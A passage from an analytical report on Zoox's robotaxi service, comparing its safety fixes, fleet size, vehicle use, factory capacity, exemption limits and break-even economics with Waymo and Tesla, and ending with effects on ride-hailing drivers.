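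The faults themselves are a better argument for the critics. Motorcyclists approaching from behind, cars edging out of driveways and double-parked vans are common in cities. Zoox should have met them thousands of times in simulation and in its test cars before it carried passengers. Zoox puts new software through a safety clearance process, so either that process missed these faults or Zoox judged them acceptable.

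The two arguments are compatible, because a company can repair faults quickly and still put too many of them on the road. The evidence that Zoox made repairs quickly is strong for the spring 2025 crashes and reasonable for the smoke. The lane crossings count most heavily against Zoox, since it knew about the problem before its public launch, took almost four months to finish the repair and opened two services in the meantime. The absence of a collision is reassuring, but with such a small fleet it was partly luck.

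A fast update is also less useful if the fault comes back. Waymo recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses, but reports of the same behaviour continued afterwards. In November, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the remedy had worked, in a case covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis. Zoox has not had to recall its vehicles twice for the same fault. However, its smoke update had been in use for less than five months by early December, and its vehicles had encountered heavy smoke at a fire only once before, so a few months without another incident are weak evidence that the update works.

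## The size and cost of the fleet, beside Waymo and Tesla

Zoox's small fleet limits how much the company can earn and how much its safety record can prove. By early August 2026, Zoox had built a little more than 100 of its purpose-built robotaxis, according to Axios. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), about 40 times as many as Zoox.

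### Riders, trips and miles

Zoox usually reports riders and Waymo reports trips, so their headline figures are not directly comparable. A trip, or ride, is one journey, however many people share it, and a rider is one person on that journey. Two friends who take a robotaxi to a concert make one trip but count as two riders. If they also take one home, they presumably count as four.

By early August, Zoox had driven just over 3 million miles and carried nearly 1 million riders. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles and was giving about 500,000 trips a week in 11 cities, so it made about as many trips every two weeks as Zoox had carried riders in total.

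Zoox's rider total has barely changed since. Maxwell put it at roughly 1 million in December, four months after Zoox began charging fares in Las Vegas. Zoox may have repeated a round number, or demand may have dropped once rides were no longer free. If the vehicles kept up their spring and summer pace, they had driven about 4 million miles by early December.

Waymo has grown faster. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its driving at 50 million miles a quarter, which would bring its total to nearly 290 million by early December. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing it to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). By late October it was in 15 metropolitan areas with 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase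 Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026).

Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 300 in Austin and 200 in Miami (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). By that estimate, Waymo has about three times as many cars in Austin as Zoox has in the whole country.

Tesla's fleet is harder to compare. NHTSA estimated in September that there were 1,000 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, but only a small number were carrying paying passengers. The estimate leaves out the ordinary Teslas the company also uses for rides.

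| | Zoox | Waymo | Tesla's Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 105 in July | 4,000 to 4,500 in October | About 1,000 in September, few in service |
| Total miles | More than 3 million in August | More than 220 million in August | No comparable figure |
| Passengers | About 1 million riders in all | About 500,000 trips a week in August | No comparable figure |
| Paid service | Las Vegas | 15 metropolitan areas | Began in Austin |

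### How much each vehicle is used

Zoox does not publish how much each vehicle is used, but its totals allow a rough estimate. In the roughly 19 weeks between 24 March and early August, the fleet added about 1 million miles and 650,000 riders. The estimate assumes an average of 100 vehicles, which is the size chief executive Aicha Evans gave for the expanded fleet.

A longer period provides a check. In early December 2025, co-founder Jesse Levinson said Zoox had passed 1 million miles the week before (Nusca, 2025, *Zoox’s road to revenue begins to materialize*). The fleet then had about 50 vehicles (Rogelberg, 2025, *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to ‘move people around’ in robotaxis*), so an average of 75 is reasonable for the 35 weeks to August. Zoox's rider total for late 2025 was about 300,000.

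| | March to August 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 19 | 35 |
| Miles added | 1 million | 2 million |
| Riders added | 650,000 | 700,000 |
| Assumed average fleet | 100 | 75 |
| Miles per vehicle per week | 530 | 760 |
| Riders per vehicle per week | 340 | 270 |

The first estimate of riders looks too high. In June, Zoox's California vehicles drove about 16,000 miles a week and carried about 3,700 riders. If the whole fleet drove 53,000 miles and carried 34,000 riders a week, vehicles in the other three cities drove only 1.2 miles per rider, including empty miles and tests. Groups of three or four taking short trips along the Strip could explain that figure, but it would be surprisingly low for an average. More likely, the March rider total was already out of date when Zoox published it, so some winter riders were counted in the spring. That error would affect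 the longer period less, so its estimate of 270 riders per vehicle a week, or just under 40 a day, is safer.

Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter is about 960 miles per car per week. Zoox's vehicles drive between half and four-fifths as far. They keep to slower streets and smaller areas, and some are still adapting to new cities.

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Rides recovered to a record of about 357,000 a week in September, after a pause in freeway service had reduced them over the summer. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were being used to prepare for new areas.

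Zoox's share of empty miles in California was similar in June, at about half, based on the trips and mileage it reported to the state.

### The Hayward factory

Zoox builds the robotaxi in a 220,000-square-foot factory in Hayward, across the bay from San Francisco. The factory can reportedly produce up to 10,000 vehicles a year. Maxwell, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, wrote that Zoox recently leased two more industrial buildings nearby, totaling over 350,000 square feet, which would give it more than two and a half times its present space.

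Actual output has been far below the nearly 200 vehicles a week that the factory would build at full capacity. The fleet grew from about 50 vehicles in December 2025 to 105 in July 2026, or by roughly two a week. That is only a guide to production, because Zoox also retires vehicles and may have others that are not yet on the road.

Zoox showed its production-intent vehicle only in June, so the slow pace before then is weak evidence about what the factory can do. But Zoox has not shown that it can build even 1,000 vehicles in a year, and Axios wrote that the company hopes to reach 10,000 "someday".

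The federal exemption would also stop Zoox from using the factory's full capacity. At full capacity, the plant would reach the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year in three months and then have to wait nine months before building more for the road. The limit becomes an obstacle only if Zoox builds more than 48 vehicles a week. To exceed it, Zoox would need revised federal standards, a change in the law or a vehicle that complies with the current standards. Leasing more space makes most sense if Zoox expects one of those changes, although it may also want the buildings for storage or repairs.

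Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to people familiar with the plans cited by Semafor. The first target looks unlikely, because as of October Waymo would have had to double its fleet in about ten weeks to meet it. But even half the second target would be twice as many cars as Zoox's exemption allows by July 2028.

### Three business models

Zoox designs and builds its vehicle, runs the depots and deals with the passengers. It doesn't share the fare with a carmaker or a depot operator, and it can change the vehicle to suit the service. For example, cabin cameras check that a vehicle is clean before it goes to the next rider, and the system tells riders if they've left a phone or a coffee behind. Levinson told Axios that this integration lets Zoox do things other companies cannot.

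Cost is a better argument for owning a factory than those features, since any company could put cameras in a car it bought. A company that builds one vehicle for one purpose can leave out parts the service does not need and make the rest easier to clean and repair. But Zoox has to pay for the factory before it knows how many vehicles it can use, and a serious delay in manufacturing, software or operations would hold up the whole business.

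Waymo buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, adds its own sensors and software, and lets partners manage some depots. The carmakers have already paid for most of the engineering and the production lines, so Waymo can expand without learning to build cars or seeking a federal exemption. Its newest vehicle is the Ojai, a van built by Geely's Zeekr brand. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported that about 300 were in commercial service.

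Waymo's disadvantage is that it depends on its suppliers. Road to Autonomy argued in August that Waymo had the most mature technology but would need a way to secure hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Zoox has not yet reached the stage of growth where that problem arises.

Tesla builds its own vehicle, as Zoox does, but it has almost two decades of manufacturing experience and 9 million cars on the road. It can spread the cost of its factories, suppliers and engineers over ordinary car sales, while Zoox has only its robotaxi. Tesla's weakness is driverless operation. Its service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had an employee in the driver's seat in August, and Tesla ran it under the kind of permit a limousine company holds.

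### Tesla's unsettled certification

Tesla has put the Cybercab on the road without an exemption. It certified that the car meets every federal standard, as Zoox did for its own vehicle in 2022, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day to examine how far Tesla relied on its own decisions that some standards do not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

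Tesla argues that the rules on manual controls don't apply to the Cybercab, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). On 10 September NHTSA sent 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Several were about standards that Zoox had needed an exemption from, including those on brakes, mirrors and turn signals. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

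Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla replied but marked the entire response as confidential. As of early November, NHTSA had neither accepted nor rejected the certification.

Zoox and Tesla have accepted different risks to move faster. Zoox accepted a limit on production and close federal supervision in return for clear permission to charge fares. Tesla has no such limit as long as its certification stands, but an adverse finding could take every Cybercab off the road. Zoox's case took more than two years from the formal investigation to the first exemption, so Tesla could build many thousands of cars before it learns whether its certification will stand.

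### What $10 billion would have to earn

Levinson told Axios that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" to expand. He did not say over what period, or exactly what the money would cover. Ten billion dollars, the smallest amount that fits his description, would come to $2 million per vehicle for a fleet of 5,000, the most the exemption allows, or $200,000 per vehicle for a fleet of 50,000.

Whether a vehicle can earn that back depends on a short calculation:

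daily profit = (paid miles × fare per mile) − (all miles × running cost per mile) − (investment per vehicle ÷ days in service)

If the $10 billion covers development, the factory and the vehicles, and each vehicle lasts five years, the investment costs $1,096 per vehicle per day with 5,000 vehicles and $110 with 50,000. Suppose each vehicle drives 150 miles a day, a little more than Waymo's average, and carries a paying passenger for half of them. Zoox doesn't publish its running costs, so the table uses a guess of $1 for every mile driven to cover electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots and remote staff.

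| Fare per paid mile | Left after running costs | Daily result with 5,000 vehicles | Daily result with 50,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | −$75 | −$1,171 | −$185 |
| $3.25 | $94 | −$1,002 | −$16 |
| $7.00 | $375 | −$721 | $265 |

The middle fare is about what passengers pay for a ride with a human driver, according to Gridwise Analytics (2026), which tracks drivers' earnings. The highest is roughly the per-mile price of a $28 ride from the Las Vegas airport to the Bellagio, assuming a route of about four miles. The lowest is the price that S&P Global expects a robotaxi business to need in order to be profitable at scale.

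With 5,000 vehicles, Zoox would have to charge about $16.60 a mile to break even, which is more than any plausible fare. The exempted fleet makes sense only as a step towards a much larger one.

With 50,000 vehicles, the break-even fare falls to about $3.50 a mile, close to the price of an ordinary ride-hailing trip. But Zoox would have to find passengers for 1.5 million trips a day, at 2.5 miles a trip. That is about 21 times as many trips as Waymo was making in August. Tourists may pay $7 a mile for a short ride to a hotel, but there are not enough of them to fill 50,000 robotaxis, so Zoox would need commuters and shoppers, who compare prices.

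Those prices may fall. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reported that Waymo's average price had dropped 3.6% since April 2025, while Uber's had risen 12% and Lyft's 7%. Tesla charged an average of $8.17 a ride in San Francisco, although its customers waited more than 15 minutes on average. Tesla was also paying an employee to sit in each car, so that price reflects its willingness to compete on price more than the cost of providing a ride.

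At $1 a mile, even the larger fleet would need far better use and much lower costs. If each vehicle drove 300 miles a day and carried passengers for three-quarters of them, running costs would have to stay below about 38 cents a mile. Remote help makes that harder. Waymo's cars in California needed it 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The rate did not change when more of the miles were empty, so a company pays for this help even when the car has no passengers.

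Zoox would need five years at the factory's full capacity to build 50,000 vehicles, and by then the first ones would be wearing out. At the exemption's annual limit, it would need twenty years. The calculation also leaves out interest and assumes that Zoox invests no more than $10 billion. If the investment reached $20 billion, the larger fleet would lose about $125 per vehicle per day at ordinary ride-hailing prices.

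### Will Amazon keep paying?

Amazon has good reasons to continue with Zoox. Uber paid drivers $20.8 billion, including tips, in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A company that can carry the same passengers without drivers could keep part of that money or use it to cut fares. Levinson said the instruction to focus on passengers came "all the way from the very top" at Amazon, even though Amazon could use driverless delivery vans. He also told Axios that Amazon understood the project would need more time and capital than Zoox had forecast.

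Waymo is an encouraging precedent for Zoox. In November 2022 the investor Christopher Hohn complained to Alphabet that enthusiasm for self-driving cars had collapsed and that competitors were leaving. Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which has since raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, Quartz reported. Waymo then arranged $5 billion in debt. Uber, by contrast, gave up its own self-driving unit in 2020 and now has to rely on partners.

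Most of the evidence of Amazon's patience comes from Zoox. Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about Levinson's spending remarks. It has also sharply increased its spending on data centres, chips and power for AI, which competes with Zoox for money. Alphabet has the same competing expense, but Waymo provides 500,000 paid trips a week and has attracted outside investors. Zoox depends on Amazon alone, and Levinson said in December 2025 that it would not bring in revenue meaningful to Amazon for at least several more years.

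Zoox's timetable has slipped too. At that same event, Levinson expected Zoox to start charging fares in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later in the year. Paid rides began in Las Vegas in August and have yet to begin in San Francisco. Regulators caused most of the delay, but it still costs Amazon money. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, which shows that a wealthy parent company can give up even after an investment of this size.

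Amazon will probably keep funding Zoox while it runs a few hundred vehicles, because that costs little compared with the rest of Amazon's business. Deciding whether to run the factory near capacity will be harder, because Amazon would have to commit billions before knowing whether passengers outside a resort city would pay enough, which it can't learn from a few months of fares in Las Vegas.

### What has happened to human drivers

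No published study measures Zoox's effect on ride-hailing drivers in any of its four cities. The available data cover robotaxis in general, most of which so far are Waymo's. Gridwise tracks drivers in five cities with robotaxis, including San Francisco and Austin but not Las Vegas or Miami.

Its January 2026 report found that drivers in the five cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year before, compared with 2.6% fewer nationwide. Quartz added that hourly base pay fell in San Francisco, Austin and Los Angeles, although drivers in most cities earned more per trip. On those figures, drivers were spending more of their time waiting.

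Newer data are less gloomy, at least for San Francisco. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The median price of a San Francisco ride stayed at $16.95, but the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. In Austin, platforms' share of the fare fell by 18.4%, while it rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. Uber and Lyft may be giving up part of their margin to keep drivers working and prices competitive.

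The two sets of results can both be true. Quarterly earnings depend on hours as well as hourly pay, so a driver who works longer can earn more over three months but less per hour. The results also cover different periods. San Francisco isn't typical either. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else that changed in these markets.

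Passengers may not gain as much as lower fares suggest. In a study described by Maryland Smith Research (2026), a robotaxi company enters with low prices, and Uber and Lyft have to match them. More people then choose a car over other transport. In many of the cases studied, traffic gets worse and customers wait longer. Robotaxis that drive half their miles empty would add to the traffic.

Zoox is too small to have a visible effect in San Francisco. It is more likely to have one in Las Vegas, where it is busiest and now takes some Uber requests that might have gone to human drivers. But Waymo and Motional began carrying passengers in Las Vegas in the same year, so it would be hard, even in a careful study, to tell how much of any change came from Zoox.
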